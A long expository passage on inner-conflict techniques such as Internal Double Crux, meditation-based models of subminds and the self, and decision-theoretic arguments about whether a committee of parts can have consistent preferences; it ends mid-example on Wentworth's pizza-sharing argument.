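Internal Double Crux (IDC) is a written dialogue between two parts of a person, in which each part has to take in something the other knows. People can use it without looking for a childhood memory. CFAR adapted it from double crux, its technique for two people who disagree, in which each person looks for the facts that would change their mind. In the handbook chapter *Internal Double Crux*, former CFAR instructor Duncan Sabien gives "propagating urges" as an earlier name for the method, and hopes that people can find motivation by seeking the truth instead of forcing or deceiving themselves.

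The dialogue starts from a "should", CFAR's word for a pressure to do something other than what one is doing. Someone watching Netflix may feel they should go for a run, and if they go, may feel they should have rested. Sabien treats both feelings as information. He advises against a fixed policy of siding with one, such as always sticking to the plan, because any such policy will often be wrong.

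### Running against Netflix

Sabien recommends following the steps exactly for the first few attempts:

1. The person draws two dots at the top of a sheet of paper, one for each side, and names them. In the handbook's example they write "go running" and "laze around". The second name shows which side they favor, so they should replace it with one that the couch side would choose for itself.
2. The side that feels more urgent goes first, or the person flips a coin. They try to feel what it is like to want that thing, without guessing from the outside what this side "would" say. Then they write down one important point that the other side is missing.
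3. The person switches sides. Before objecting, they write down something true in what they have just read, however grudgingly.
4. Still on the second side, they add one point of their own. Here it is that the week has been rough, so skipping three runs in a row makes some sense.
5. They repeat steps 3 and 4 until the disagreement dissolves or turns into a different one.

The person also acts as moderator and has to give extra support to whichever side they like less. Sabien suggests picturing the sides as two angry kindergarteners. In his example, the running side soon skips the acknowledgment and makes several complaints at once, including one about gaining fifteen pounds. The couch side then has an outburst. The moderator leaves the outburst on the page and asks for the missing acknowledgment. A side that can't find words can scribble or draw a picture.

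According to Sabien, the argument about running usually stands for a deeper one, just as couples who argue about the dishes are usually arguing about something else. The person then starts again on a new sheet of paper, with new names for the two sides.

Sabien justifies all these rules by describing what happens without them. An adult can make two kindergarteners stop fighting, but they will start again when the adult leaves the room. Similarly, someone who forces themselves to run has to keep doing so, and he says this uses up willpower. Large replication studies of ego depletion make the willpower claim doubtful, at least for short efforts. But he can still argue that people who have to force themselves enjoy the run less and may stop going.

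### Whether two well-informed parts can disagree

IDC is based on an analogy with disagreements between people. If two people have the same information but predict different things, at least one of them is wrong. Sabien argues that the same is true of one person with contradictory beliefs or desires. The person on the couch has one model in which running serves their goals and another in which it doesn't, and these can't both be true. He thinks both are usually wrong or incomplete. The model that favors running includes health and social standing, while the one that favors the couch includes energy, comfort and whether the new episode of *Stranger Things* is likely to be good.

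The analogy works for predictions but not for desires. "It will rain" and "it won't rain" contradict each other, but a wish to run and a wish to watch television only compete for the same hour. The two sides can agree on all the facts and still disagree about whether to run. Suppose both expect a run to add 4 points of fitness and subtract 3 points of comfort. If the running side counts fitness double, it scores the run at 2 × 4 − 3 = 5. If the television side counts comfort double, it scores the run at 4 − 2 × 3 = −2.

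IDC could settle a slightly different case, in which the couch side has been imagining a hard run but a slow one would do as much good and reduce comfort by only 1 point. The couch side's score then rises to 4 − 2 × 1 = 2, and both sides favor going.

Sabien could reply that the parts have the same ultimate aim, since he writes that the part that wants Netflix thinks staying on the couch will make for a better life. If both sides wanted the best life for the same person, had the same facts and reasoned correctly, they would agree. But he also describes the parts as focusing on different subsets of the person's goals. They would then have to decide how much comfort to give up for how much fitness, which no fact about running can settle. They could agree to run on Mondays and Thursdays, which may be a good arrangement, but neither side would have learned that it was mistaken.

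Hyperbolic discounting, one of the ideas from which Sabien derives IDC, is a counterexample to the premise. Maud in the evening and Maud at 6 AM can have all the same facts and still rank the options differently.

A dialogue might still help if Maud tried to speak from MorningMaud's point of view, as step 2 requires. She might remember that what she dreads is the cold room and set a heater to come on at 5:45. Looking for a missing fact takes only a sheet of paper and half an hour. The premise is a reasonable first guess, but it does not hold for every conflict.

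### Focusing, factoring and listening to parts

Focusing, developed by the psychotherapist Eugene Gendlin, is a way of putting a vague feeling into words. The person attends to a "felt sense" of a situation, describes it, notices whether the words seem to fit, and tries others if they don't. Maud might say "I'm dreading today's meeting" and feel nothing, then say "I'm dreading the cold" and feel that this is right. People doing IDC check each sentence they write in the same way. The check can fail because a description can feel right without being true. Richard, the coherence therapy patient, also readily agreed with his therapist's explanation of his silence.

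In goal factoring, a person lists what they hope to get from an action and looks for other ways to get each thing, which requires no inner dialogue. CFAR applied this to its own workshops when announcing new ones in September 2025. It suggested that people who mainly wanted a break could go camping with friends, those who wanted to support the rationality movement could start a local meetup, and those who wanted to achieve more could write weekly reviews.

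Aversion factoring applies the same method to reluctance. The would-be runner might find that they dislike the cold, that their shoes hurt, and that they don't want the neighbors to watch. New shoes would stop the pain and a different route would avoid the neighbors, and the person can then decide whether the cold is a good enough reason to stay in. The technique treats reluctance as a set of separate problems, so it can work whether or not the person has a part that wants to stay home.

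Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who has written a series of essays on fear and inner conflict, focuses more on why a part might not explain itself. In his example, one part of a person wants to donate more to charity and another wants to spend more on holidays with friends. The first may be afraid of seeming selfish, and the second of not seeming cool. Each would weaken its case by admitting its fear, so the person becomes defensive on behalf of both. This may show up as anger, jokes, or a sudden interest in abstract analysis.

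Ngo advises finding out what the defensiveness is for, without arguing against it. If a question about a part gets no answer, the person can ask what the part is trying to avoid by not answering, and what would make it feel safer. Ngo often has to ask his own intellectual side to step back so that he can notice what he feels. Once the fear is clear, he recommends providing evidence that the feared thing won't happen, which he expects to change the underlying memory through reconsolidation. The experiments on fear in people give only weak support for the reconsolidation explanation, though giving the part such evidence could also help through ordinary learning. Ngo doubts that there is a clear line between listening to a part and inventing one.

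In Sotala's model, these techniques all work the way the therapist's conversation with the "confuser" did, by bringing a background expectation into the workspace. Sotala calls the result integration, as opposed to one part suppressing another. If this is right, the techniques should help most when the relevant knowledge is already somewhere in the person's mind, and least when both sides already know all the relevant facts but want different things.

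### What participants report

Sabien says IDC has "no formal research backing". He writes that it follows from ideas CFAR has some confidence in, but describes two of them, Internal Family Systems and Minsky's society of mind, as useful even if wrong. Otherwise he relies on CFAR's experience that participants end up feeling more motivated and less conflicted.

The alignment researcher Alex Turner gave one of the most enthusiastic reports of IDC. He said he had used it over two weeks to solve several long-standing problems, often in under five minutes. They included a phobia of bees and flies and a belief that attendance at his events measured his worth. As far as he could tell, the changes were permanent, though he added that this much success was apparently unusual.

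Turner's published example concerns an internship in AI safety research. A side he called Realist feared that a rejection would show he lacked promise. Another, Fire, answered that he had been studying the subject for only a few months, in his free time, and that other applicants might have had a year or more. A third side interrupted, worried that he would become careless if he stopped feeling bad about the state of the world. The exchange took two minutes and was about half words and half emotions. Turner thought the two sides had to feel warmly toward each other, like best friends who are upset, and that detached arguments changed nothing.

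He later added a note that within a year or two he could no longer resolve conflicts this way and didn't know why. He didn't say there that the old problems had come back, but his experience resembles that of the commenter on Alexander's oath, who found that every technique worked for a while and then stopped.

CFAR also surveyed its participants. Keys, in *2015 Longitudinal Study*, compared people's answers from about a week before a workshop with their answers about a year later. Of 196 people who completed the first survey, 135 completed the second. They improved significantly on 13 of 24 measures, far more than chance would produce. These are some of the results:

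| Measure | Change (d) |
|---|---|
| Using effective approaches to projects | 0.45 |
| Finding that emotions help more than they hinder | 0.41 |
| Satisfaction with work or study | 0.36 |
| Feeling less stuck in life | 0.31 |
| Share of work time spent on what one felt like doing | 0.24 |
| Income | 0.05 (not significant) |
| Hours worked | −0.10 (not significant) |

The fifth measure comes closest to what IDC is meant to achieve. People reported feeling like doing the task at hand for 56% of their working time before the workshop and 63% a year later, an increase of about half an hour in an eight-hour day.

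The study had no control group, because CFAR would have had to find people who wanted to attend and then keep them away for a year. People may sign up when their lives are going unusually badly, in which case they would probably have improved anyway. When Keys asked CFAR's staff, they leaned slightly toward thinking that people arrive at a high point, but this was a guess, since they see participants for only four days. He also acknowledged that workshops teach people which answers are desirable, such as that they plan for obstacles and have helpful emotions. These examples belong to the two measures with the largest changes.

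Keys dealt with some other doubts more successfully. Conscientiousness normally rises by about 0.03 standard deviations a year at this age, but it rose by 0.24 here. If everyone who skipped the second survey had not changed, the average changes would be about a third smaller. The reduction is probably less than that, because the average improvement was the same in the two workshops where CFAR got 88% of people to reply.

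In *My experience of the 2025 CFAR Workshop*, a participant in one of the new workshops compared the 0.36 for work satisfaction with the effect of antidepressants, about 0.3. A reader pointed out that the antidepressant figure is the advantage over a placebo, while CFAR's figure includes any placebo effect. The participant agreed and suggested comparing CFAR's workshops with other gatherings of rationalists.

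CFAR ran a small randomized trial in 2012. Keys reports that the trial found increases in emotional stability and in people's confidence that they could handle challenges. When a member of the control group complained that CFAR had never published the full results, CFAR replied that the trial had been too small to be informative, but that not publishing it had been a mistake.

Even a perfect trial of the workshops would show little about IDC, because participants also learn other techniques, make friends and sometimes change jobs. In its 2017 impact report, CFAR listed this among the hard questions about its alumni, along with what they would have done otherwise.

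Among the techniques researchers have tested, two-chair dialogue is the most similar to IDC. In this exercise from emotion-focused therapy, a client changes seats to speak for each side of a conflict. A therapist guides the conversation and can notice when one side is taking over. A person using IDC has to do both alone, so good results for two-chair dialogue would not show that IDC also works.

### When the articulate side wins

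Anna Salamon, who helped develop IDC at CFAR, came to think that it often went wrong in this way. She thought people used verbal reasoning to confuse or overpower less verbal parts of themselves, even when the reasoning was mistaken. Her example is a man she calls Bob, who had burned out badly while working on AI safety. After an IDC session with her, he happily reported that he was no longer very worried about burning out. He returned to the work and burned out badly again about a year later. Salamon knew of several similar cases involving other people and conflicts, and she concluded that IDC often convinced people of things they already had a motive to believe.

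Bob might have burned out a second time without IDC. In *What should you change in response to an “emergency”?*, Salamon describes burnout as common among people working on AI safety. To judge whether he would have, we would need to know how many others in his position went back to the work without an IDC session, and what happened to them.

But Bob's case also weakens the main evidence for IDC. CFAR's confidence in the technique rests largely on participants who felt that their conflict was over, and Bob felt that too. If someone can feel at peace because they have stopped hearing one side of the conflict, researchers need to find out what people do months later.

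The format may contribute to the problem. A person can fill a page with arguments for one side but write little more than "I don't want to" on behalf of exhaustion. We should expect this if Ngo is right that reasoning usually serves one emotional part against others, so that a person who seems to be weighing arguments may be watching one part win. The handbook's scribbles and drawings are meant to help the quieter side, but the moderator still has to interpret them.

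When a reader of *Internal Double Crux* asked about Salamon's concerns, Sabien replied that nobody had reported this problem to him. He had taught the handbook version about a dozen times, to rooms of 30 people. He said this version was older and that Salamon had kept developing hers separately. Another reader thought the bias toward verbal parts was real. They described people who take in everything the verbal side cares about but only 30% of what the other side cares about, then believe they have resolved the conflict. Sabien agreed and said this was partly why he teaches Focusing first.

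His lack of reports is weaker evidence than the number of students suggests. People with this problem think the technique has worked, so they have nothing to complain about when the class ends. Salamon learned what had happened to Bob only because she was still in touch with him a year later. Both of them could be right about what they saw.

Sabien also argued that Salamon's cases involve a misuse of IDC. He said people should use it when they feel torn, not to talk themselves into a decision they have already made. He had seen several sessions end with someone choosing the option that seemed less virtuous. Researchers could test the two explanations by having participants write down before a session which side they wish would win, then recording what they decide and whether they still endorse it a year later. If the preferred side almost always won and people often regretted the decision,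 that would favor Salamon's explanation over Sabien's.

### What CFAR has taught since

CFAR ran about sixty retreats between 2012 and 2020. *June 2025 Experimental Mini-Workshop* (Kingsley, 2025) describes four later workshops in Czechia in autumn 2022 and a short program at a summer camp in June 2025. In September 2025, CFAR announced two full workshops, one in California and one near Austin, Texas. Sabien, who had left CFAR in 2019, advised people not to go because he did not trust some of the staff to take proper care of participants.

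CFAR listed the older classes that it would probably include, such as Focusing and goal factoring, but IDC is not among them. The participant who wrote about the Austin workshop doesn't mention IDC either, but did enjoy a class on finding cruxes with a partner. CFAR may have dropped IDC or just not listed it.

The idea of a mind with many parts remains in the new material. One theme is the economist Friedrich Hayek's account of how an economy combines knowledge scattered among many people, which CFAR uses as a metaphor for action within a mind. Hayek's account depends on respect for property rights. If the metaphor holds, a part could influence what a person does without winning an argument, much as a shopper affects prices without explaining what they want. That would suit the less verbal parts that Salamon was worried about, though CFAR hasn't said this is why it chose the theme.

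In *Comment reply*, Salamon wrote that CFAR had made less progress toward a real art of rationality than one might have hoped. CFAR's instructors have also admitted that they kept or dropped classes largely based on how useful they personally found them, and paid too little attention to whether the classes helped anyone make lasting progress on outside problems. The 2025 announcement asks readers what data CFAR should collect to find out how its participants are doing.

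## Meditation, subminds and the sense of self

Internal Double Crux and Focusing only work if a person notices a reaction while it is happening. Someone absorbed in anger doesn't think to ask what the anger is about. Sotala argues that meditation trains this noticing and so makes such techniques more effective. He relies mainly on *The Mind Illuminated*, a meditation manual by Yates, Immergut and Graves that combines Buddhist teaching with cognitive psychology and sets out ten stages of practice. John Yates taught under the name Culadasa.

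### The submind model

The manual treats the stream of consciousness as a series of separate moments, each containing one mental object, such as a sound or an intention. "Subminds" supply these objects. In an interview for The One You Feed, Culadasa described sensory subminds, which take in information from the senses, and discriminating subminds, which think and feel. Subminds compete for attention, and the conscious mind is only the place where their products appear. Sotala considers this much the same as the global workspace.

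The model explains why it is hard to keep one's attention on the breath. A person intends to do this, but no single submind can decide what stays in consciousness. A planning submind brings up dinner, and because planning has usually been rewarding, thoughts of dinner replace the breath. Five minutes later the person has chosen a meal and suddenly remembers the breath. Attention becomes stable only when enough subminds support the same intention.

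Goodreads' *The Mind Illuminated Quotes* distinguishes two ways subminds can unite. In śamatha, a state of calm and stable attention, they unite temporarily around a shared intention. Afterwards, each goes back to directing the mind's resources toward its own goals. Unification around "Insight", the understanding that practice is meant to produce, is supposed to be permanent. So even by the manual's account, an hour of calm in the evening wouldn't give Maud's subminds a lasting agreement about 6 AM. Supporting the claim of permanence would require following meditators for years and observing what they do outside their sessions.

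### Learning to notice one's own thoughts

In *Subagents, introspective awareness, and blending* (2019), Sotala imagines a robot that can be conscious of only one thing at a time. It registers that it is raining, then that its battery is low, then that there are protesters outside. By the third step it doesn't know that it ever thought about rain, unless some subsystem kept a record. That subsystem can later put a new object into consciousness: "At time 1, there was the thought that it's raining." Sotala calls this introspective awareness, a summary of recent mental activity that a dedicated subsystem produces.

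Sotala uses the idea to answer the psychologist Susan Blackmore, who denies that there is a stream of consciousness. She has her students ask themselves "Am I conscious now?" many times a day. They always seem to be conscious when they ask, but become less and less sure about the moment before. Blackmore concludes that the brain makes up a story about the previous moment when asked for one. Sotala replies that people can be aware of something without keeping any record that they were. When he began checking, on walks, what he had just been thinking, he found many thoughts he would normally have forgotten. But Blackmore could say that his brain made up those stories too, and nobody else can check what he was thinking.

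Sotala explains how breath meditation trains this subsystem in *A mechanistic model of meditation* (2019):

1. The person tries to follow the breath, forgets, and eventually notices having forgotten. They congratulate themselves and return to the breath.
2. The satisfaction rewards the process that noticed, so it becomes slightly more likely to act next time. Periods of mind-wandering get shorter.
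3. The person then watches for distractions as well as the breath. A process that looks only for the breath will keep finding it and report success, even while other thoughts come and go. The thought "I'm meditating well" can even become rewarding in itself, whether or not it is true.
4. The person traces distractions back to where they began. If a smell led to the thought of cookies and then to dinner, they may notice the next smell before it leads anywhere.

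In this account, the reward has to come when people notice that their mind has wandered. Those who scold themselves at that moment would be punishing the process they want to strengthen.

Sotala compares introspective awareness to a sense. He cites a review reporting that practice improves how well people judge colors, weights and musical pitch, and he sees no reason why the brain couldn't learn finer distinctions among its own activities. But a person learning to judge weights can check their guesses on a scale. A meditator gets reliable feedback about having forgotten the breath, but very little about subtler things, such as whether an irritation began with a noise or a memory.

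*Thoughtseeds as Latent Causes* (Kavi, Friedman and Patow, 2026) presents a computational model of breath meditation that moves among four states: breath focus, mind-wandering, meta-awareness and redirecting attention. The sequence closely resembles Sotala's. But the researchers built meta-awareness into the model, so it can show how such a process might work but not that human brains have a separate process for meta-awareness.

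### Seeing a thought as a thought

Internal Family Systems therapists call it "blending" when a part sends emotional content into consciousness. Sotala uses the word for cases where the person takes everything the part produces as fact. The robot's equivalent is the thought "It's raining." If the robot instead has the thought "Sensor 62 is reporting that it's raining", one subsystem can add that sensor 62 is right only 38% of the time, and another can lower the robot's confidence that it's raining. They can't do this when the thought is only "It's raining", because the workspace doesn't include where the belief came from.

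Sotala describes three degrees of blending, using the example of someone who is angry with a friend. When fully blended, they take it as fact that the friend is a horrible person. When partially blended, they realize that this judgment may be unfair but still speak in an angry tone. When unblended, they know that some part of them holds this opinion, but the rest of their mind doesn't treat it as established.

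Maud, lying in bed, might move from "It's too cold to get up" to "I'm having the thought that it's too cold to get up." Other systems could then compare the thought with the fact that the heater is on. But this mechanism doesn't favor her better judgment, because she could step back just as easily from the thought "I ought to get up." Sotala also notes that intense emotions tend to shut down introspective awareness even in experienced meditators, so that awareness may be missing when a person needs it most.

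The mechanism depends on the idea that describing a feeling doesn't set off the same reactions as having it. In Sotala's account, anxiety in the workspace triggers plans to escape. When moments of observing the anxiety alternate with moments of feeling it, the anxiety takes up fewer moments and the urge to escape weakens. Counting ceiling tiles would also leave less room for anxiety, but if Sotala is right, people who describe their anxiety should do better than people who count, because only a description lets other subsystems examine what the anxiety is about.

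He also found that the same skill can be used for suppression. Once, when he had to work but felt intensely anxious about not wanting to, he let himself notice that he felt better whenever his attention was on the work. After a while the anxiety suddenly vanished. He got the work done, but the experience felt "internally violent". He considers the manual's system generally safe until about the sixth of its ten stages and advises caution after that. A teacher of the system told him that people who try to suppress their desires with it usually just stop making progress.

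This is a problem for the claim that stable attention comes from agreement among subminds. Sotala's attention was stable because something had shut the anxiety out, which might feel much like agreement. He was at about stage six when he wrote the essay. Concentration practice later stopped working for him, and he fell back to stage two or three without knowing why.

### The self as a marker on a map

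Buddhist teachers interpret the idea of "no-self" in different ways. In *A non-mystical explanation of "no-self"* (2020), Sotala adopts the interpretation that people exist in the ordinary sense but have no permanent inner owner who feels, decides and gives orders.

Sotala invites readers to look at an object and notice what it feels like to be the one looking. When he looks at a plant, he finds a tension behind his eyes that feels like "me". He guesses that one subsystem supplies the sight of the plant and another the tension, while a third tags the tension as his location and combines everything into "I am seeing the plant." The tag works like the words "YOU ARE HERE" on a map. Other subsystems need it to plan and navigate, but they treat it as the place from which someone is looking. Sotala argues that it can't be that place, because a person who can see the tag must be looking from somewhere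 else.

In support, he points out that the brain has several systems for tracking the body's location, and that people can feel they are outside their bodies when these systems disagree. He also mentions that the visual cortex is at the back of the head, not behind the eyes. This second point is weaker, because the marker is supposed to indicate where the view is from, which really is the eyes, wherever in the brain the map is drawn. So the marker may be quite accurate about location, and the mistake is to treat it as the thing in control.

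In Sotala's model, behavior is controlled by a selection process that no subsystem directs. A person can therefore consciously intend something without controlling whether they intend it. Meditation can't confirm this directly, because the selection happens before anything becomes conscious. Sotala infers this from the workspace and bidding models, so the claim is only as reliable as those models.

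Sotala's explanation of why people can't reach a no-self state by trying is more original. Planning means imagining a route from one's current state to a desired one. To plan "a state in which I have no sense of self", the planner has to keep checking whether "I" have one, which produces a sense of self. Sotala compares this to asking Google Maps for a route to a place where Google Maps is turned off. Some traditions avoid this problem by giving the planner a task it can do, such as labeling each experience "seeing" or "hearing". Others try to quiet the planner briefly, as happens when someone is absorbed in a difficult task.

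A LessWrong reviewer liked the essay's aim more than its result, and complained that it never defines no-self in one clear sentence. Sotala accepted that the complaint was fair.

### Byrnes's inner willing self

Steven Byrnes, a physicist and AI researcher, starts with a single learning system instead of many subagents. In his 2024 series *Intuitive Self-Models*, revised in January 2026, he argues that the cortex learns to predict whatever it encounters, including its own activity. Scott Alexander summarizes the approach in *Practically-A-Book Review*.

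*The Active Self*, the third essay, explains how this system could come to believe in an inner decider. A rock in the hand soon stops being surprising, and people stop attending to the unpredictable details of television static. A live mouse, however, keeps doing unpredictable things that are worth attending to. Byrnes thinks the brain treats this surprisingness as a property of the mouse, and he calls that property "vitalistic force". Sometimes people can't predict a creature's movements but can predict the result, as when someone reaches for a cup and ends up drinking coffee. The brain then models the creature as wanting that result.

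A small child's brain finds the same pattern in itself. An appealing thought comes up, planning begins, and the plan, though unpredictable, often leads to what the thought was about. The brain concludes that something inside it wants things. Byrnes calls this imagined cause the Active Self and argues that it doesn't correspond to anything real.

People attribute some of their motives to the Active Self and experience others as urges that intrude on it. Maud probably thinks of the plan to get up as hers and the urge to stay in bed as something that happens to her. Byrnes holds that her brain's algorithms produce both, and that the division between them is part of how she pictures herself. His account can therefore explain why people feel divided without assuming that the brain is divided in the same way.

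In *Awakening / Enlightenment / PNSE*, Byrnes suggests that what meditators call awakening is the ordinary self-model without the Active Self. PNSE stands for "persistent non-symbolic experience", a label the researcher Martin chose because his interviewees would accept it. As meditators repeatedly notice that each thought has its own causes, fewer thoughts seem to come from an inner decider, until the concept of the Active Self stops being active. Byrnes has meditated for only a few hours in his life and says he holds these views with low confidence.

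Some of Martin's participants reported having no sense of agency and no ability to make decisions. Yet some of them functioned well in demanding environments, including a doctoral student, a young professor and an executive. Byrnes compares this to telling Julius Caesar that Jupiter doesn't make lightning. Caesar might conclude that there is no lightning, when it just has another cause.

### Where the two accounts differ

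Byrnes lists Sotala's essays among his sources. Both writers deny that there is an inner controller and expect that trying to get rid of the self will strengthen it, but they make different predictions about at least three things.

Sotala and Byrnes differ most clearly on how often advanced meditators think about their own mental states. Sotala's unblending works by adding moments of introspective awareness, so people who do it well should have more of them. Byrnes predicts that people without an Active Self have fewer thoughts about what is in their awareness, and says that Martin's interviews support this. Sotala could reply that he is describing the training and Byrnes the result. In that case, such thoughts should become more common with practice and then decline. Researchers could check this by interrupting people at random times and asking what they were thinking.

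Sotala and Byrnes also differ about memory. Sotala blames forgetting his thoughts on a lack of introspective awareness, so training should help people remember what they were thinking. Byrnes expects advanced meditators to forget appointments, because they have fewer thoughts to remind them of the rest of their day. He also expects them to feel that they remember little of their lives, even when the memories are intact. Martin reported both complaints, but the judgment about whether the memories were intact rested on the interviewer's impression.

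Finally, unblending should weaken any thought that a person has taken as fact, including "My friend is horrible." Byrnes expects a strong effect mainly on distress about distress. For example, someone whose friend writes that she has news about her health may be anxious about her, and then anxious about being so anxious. Without an Active Self to connect awareness with bodily feelings, the second anxiety no longer sustains itself, while the first should ease only indirectly.

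*Meditation insights as phase shifts in your self-model* (2025), a reply to Byrnes, argues that meditation also changes where people draw the boundary between themselves and the world. Sotala quotes a meditator who was raking leaves on a retreat when the rake, the ground and the sky all came to seem like "me". Byrnes thinks his own account covers such cases, because if awareness no longer has a special connection to one's own body, the body and a couch are both just things that appear in awareness.

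Controlled trials of attention or self-control can't easily settle these disagreements, because both writers would expect practice to help. A clear benefit could come from better noticing, a changed self-model or simple practice at concentrating. A course of a few weeks also can't test claims about people who have meditated for thousands of hours.

### Harms

Both writers warn about the risks of meditation. Sotala says that it can bring up traumatic memories before a person is ready for them, and that people sometimes need professional help as a result. He has also heard advanced meditators say that their conscience no longer lets them eat animal products or tell white lies. Byrnes cites a LessWrong writer, lsusr, who described a "total psychotic break" brought on by meditation, and the meditation teacher Daniel Ingram, who writes about periods of persistent misery. Another teacher, Adyashanti,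 reported that some students with memory problems had gone for Alzheimer's tests.

These cases show that serious harm can follow intensive practice, but not how often it does or whether meditation caused it. Byrnes adds that lsusr, Ingram and most others who reach such states are glad they did. He doesn't find this very reassuring, since someone brainwashed into caring only about paperclips would be glad too. People who gave up early or became ill are also less likely to write books about meditation, so a survey estimating the risk has to include everyone who started.

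### How much meditators can see

First-person reports are the main evidence for both accounts, and they are a poor guide to how the mind is built. Martin's participants often felt certain that they were experiencing a truer reality, but moving to a new state often overturned what they had believed about the last one. Some who had known only one such state insisted that people who described theirs differently didn't have the real thing. Sotala notes that similar practices lead some schools to conclude that there is no self, and others, mostly Hindu, that everything is self.

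Teachers also tell students what they will find. Ingram instructs readers to notice that sensations, and even intentions, arise on their own. A student who practices this for a thousand hours and then reports that intentions arise on their own may have discovered something, or may have learned to experience intentions that way. A commenter on Byrnes's post warned that many people try so hard for awakening that they achieve only their own idea of it. Another, writing from a Tibetan perspective, objected that Byrnes describes only the stance of a detached witness, and that this stance is another division to overcome.

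In his Slate Star Codex review of the manual, Alexander wrote that he had learned its distinction between attention and awareness but couldn't find it in two or three trial sessions. Suggestion, at least, doesn't work instantly. He may have needed more practice to notice the distinction, or more time to be persuaded that it was there.

The reports are better evidence that the ordinary sense of self can change. If Martin's participants described their experience accurately, people can hold demanding jobs without feeling that anyone inside is making the decisions. That is evidence against the idea that complicated planning depends on this feeling. We can't infer much from it about whether the brain contains subagents with goals, because a single learning system that heard a lot about subminds might come to experience its thoughts as theirs. *Introspection in Group Minds, Disunities of Consciousness,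 and Indiscrete Persons* argues that there may be no definite border between a mind examining itself and several minds communicating, so it may be unclear which of these is happening when a meditator observes a submind.

Researchers could measure how much teaching influences reports of subminds by giving beginners the same breathing exercise with different explanations. They could tell one group that competing subminds cause distraction, tell another that a single mind is shifting its attention, and give a third no theory. If all three became equally quick to notice mind-wandering, but only the first reported subminds, those reports would mostly reflect the teacher's explanation.

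## Whether a committee of parts can be consistent

Meditators' reports are a poor guide to how many parts a mind has, but choices might be a better one. Anyone can see whether a person chooses coffee or tea, and mathematicians have worked out which patterns of choice a single utility function can describe. Some alignment researchers have asked what a group of parts would choose if each part were perfectly consistent, and whether choosing as a group would leave the parts worse off.

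### The money pump

The person from the start chooses coffee over tea, tea over water and water over coffee. If they have water and will pay a penny to swap for any drink they prefer, they will swap the water for tea, the tea for coffee, and the coffee for water. They then have the drink they started with but are three pennies poorer, and they will accept the same offers again. Philosophers call this a money pump. It works only on circular preferences, because a person without them eventually reaches something they won't pay to exchange.

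A person with cyclic preferences can avoid the money pump if they foresee it and decide in advance to stop at coffee. But they then have to act against one of their own preferences by turning down water, which they prefer to coffee.

Incomplete preferences don't have this problem. Someone may be unable to rank a career as an accountant against a career as a musician. If they were indifferent, an extra dollar of salary would tip them toward accounting, so if the dollar makes no difference, their preferences have a gap. They can keep whichever career they have, and nobody can drain their money by offering them the other.

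This matters because a utility function ranks every option against every other. By the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, an agent can be represented as maximizing expected utility if and only if its preferences satisfy four axioms, including completeness. But the theorem doesn't show that an agent loses anything by violating an axiom. As the philosopher Elliott Thornley stresses in *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), showing that requires a money-pump argument, and money-pump arguments rest on assumptions that could be false.

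### A committee in which every member has a veto

John Wentworth's *Why Subagents?* (2019) uses this gap to argue for subagents. In his example, someone who likes both pepperoni and mushrooms on a pizza won't swap a pepperoni pizza for a mushroom one, or the reverse. A single ranking can't describe this. If one pizza ranked higher, the person would swap the other for it, and if the two ranked equally, the person would swap freely in either direction.

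Two members with vetoes can describe it. One cares only about pepperoni and the other only about mushrooms:

| Pizza | Pepperoni member | Mushroom member |
|---|---|---|
| Plain cheese | 0 | 0 |
| Pepperoni | 1 | 0 |
| Mushroom | 0 | 1 |
| Both toppings | 1 | 1 |

The committee accepts a swap if at least one of its two members gains and neither loses. Every swap it accepts raises the total score, so no series of accepted swaps can return it to an option it has already given up.

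Wentworth argued that a veto committee can represent any preferences that contain no cycles. The smallest number of members needed is the order dimension of the preferences. It is two for this pizza eater, and three if we add olives and a member who cares about them. With ten toppings there are 1,024 possible pizzas, but ten members are enough. Less orderly preferences over 1,024 options need more members, up to 512 in the worst case, when the committee is hardly simpler than a list of the preferences.

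He also used committees to explain preferences that depend on the path taken. Suppose a traveler prefers New York to Boston after coming from Washington, but Boston to New York after coming from Philadelphia. These preferences look contradictory if we record only the city, but not if we treat "New York, from Washington" and "New York, from Philadelphia" as two different states, since the traveler carries some memory or mood that an observer can't see. No swap turns one state into the other, so the traveler never has to rank them. Hidden state therefore produces gaps in the traveler's preferences, which a committee can also represent.

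Wentworth's main example was financial markets. The hidden state of a market is how much wealth each trader has. If traders who like gold happen to make money early on, the market as a whole will hold a different mix of assets later, even if prices end up the same. Wentworth took this to mean that markets have no utility function in general. In the comments on his later post, *Why Not Subagents?*, a reader reported searching the economics literature and finding no general proof of this.

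The 2019 argument covered only choices between certain outcomes, and Wentworth called the extension to uncertainty wide open. Statisticians had already done some of this work. *The shape of incomplete preferences* (Nau 2006) started from a standard set of axioms for choices between gambles and removed completeness. The resulting preferences correspond to a set of expected utilities instead of one. With a further axiom, each member of the set has its own probabilities and values, so the set is like a committee whose members disagree about both facts and goals. This result doesn't cover the traveler, whose preferences change with the route.

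### Vetoes, votes and bids

The voting rule matters at least as much as the members. Suppose three parts of a person rank drinks as follows, and the person goes with the majority:

- coffee, tea, water
- tea, water, coffee
- water, coffee, tea

A person whose three parts decide by majority vote can be open to a money pump even if each part is consistent. This happens if two parts prefer coffee to tea, two prefer tea to water, and two prefer water to coffee. A committee with vetoes avoids this only because it does nothing whenever its members disagree.

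In Sotala's model, parts bid on options rather than holding formal vetoes. At any moment, the bid totals rank the options without a cycle, but the ranking can change when the weights change. When a reader of *Why Subagents?* raised the difference between bids and vetoes, Sotala suggested that some subagents are strong enough to block a particular decision. Those subagents, considered alone, resemble a committee that needs unanimous agreement.

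That describes a person who stays in a job because every alternative frightens some part of them, but it doesn't describe Maud. If the part of her that wants to sleep had a veto and could look ahead, it would have stopped her from setting the alarm. Instead she sets it and then snoozes, which gives her neither an early start nor unbroken sleep. Both parts would prefer no alarm, so a committee whose members had vetoes would drop it. Her behavior fits better with control passing from one set of preferences to another, as in Ainslie's model.

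### Trading vetoes for a contract

The AI safety researcher Nate Soares persuaded Wentworth that he had missed something. Their debate, which Soares wrote up in *A stylized dialogue on John Wentworth's claims about markets*, was about whether traders who can sign contracts would come to act as a single maximizer. Wentworth and Lorell (2023), in *Why Not Subagents?*, set out the argument and withdrew the claim that a veto committee wastes nothing. In their example, John and David have to share a pizza:

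| Pizza | David | John |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese | 0 | 0 |
| Mushroom | 1 | 2 |
| Pepperoni | 2 | 3 |
| Anchovy | 3 | 1 |
| Sausage | 4 | 4 |

Someone occasionally offers John and David a randomly chosen pizza in exchange for the one they have, and they accept only if both prefer it. If they have mushroom and the offer is anchovy, John vetoes it. If they have anchovy and the offer is pepperoni, David vetoes it. So they can't trade from mushroom to pepperoni by way of anchovy, even though both prefer pepperoni to mushroom.

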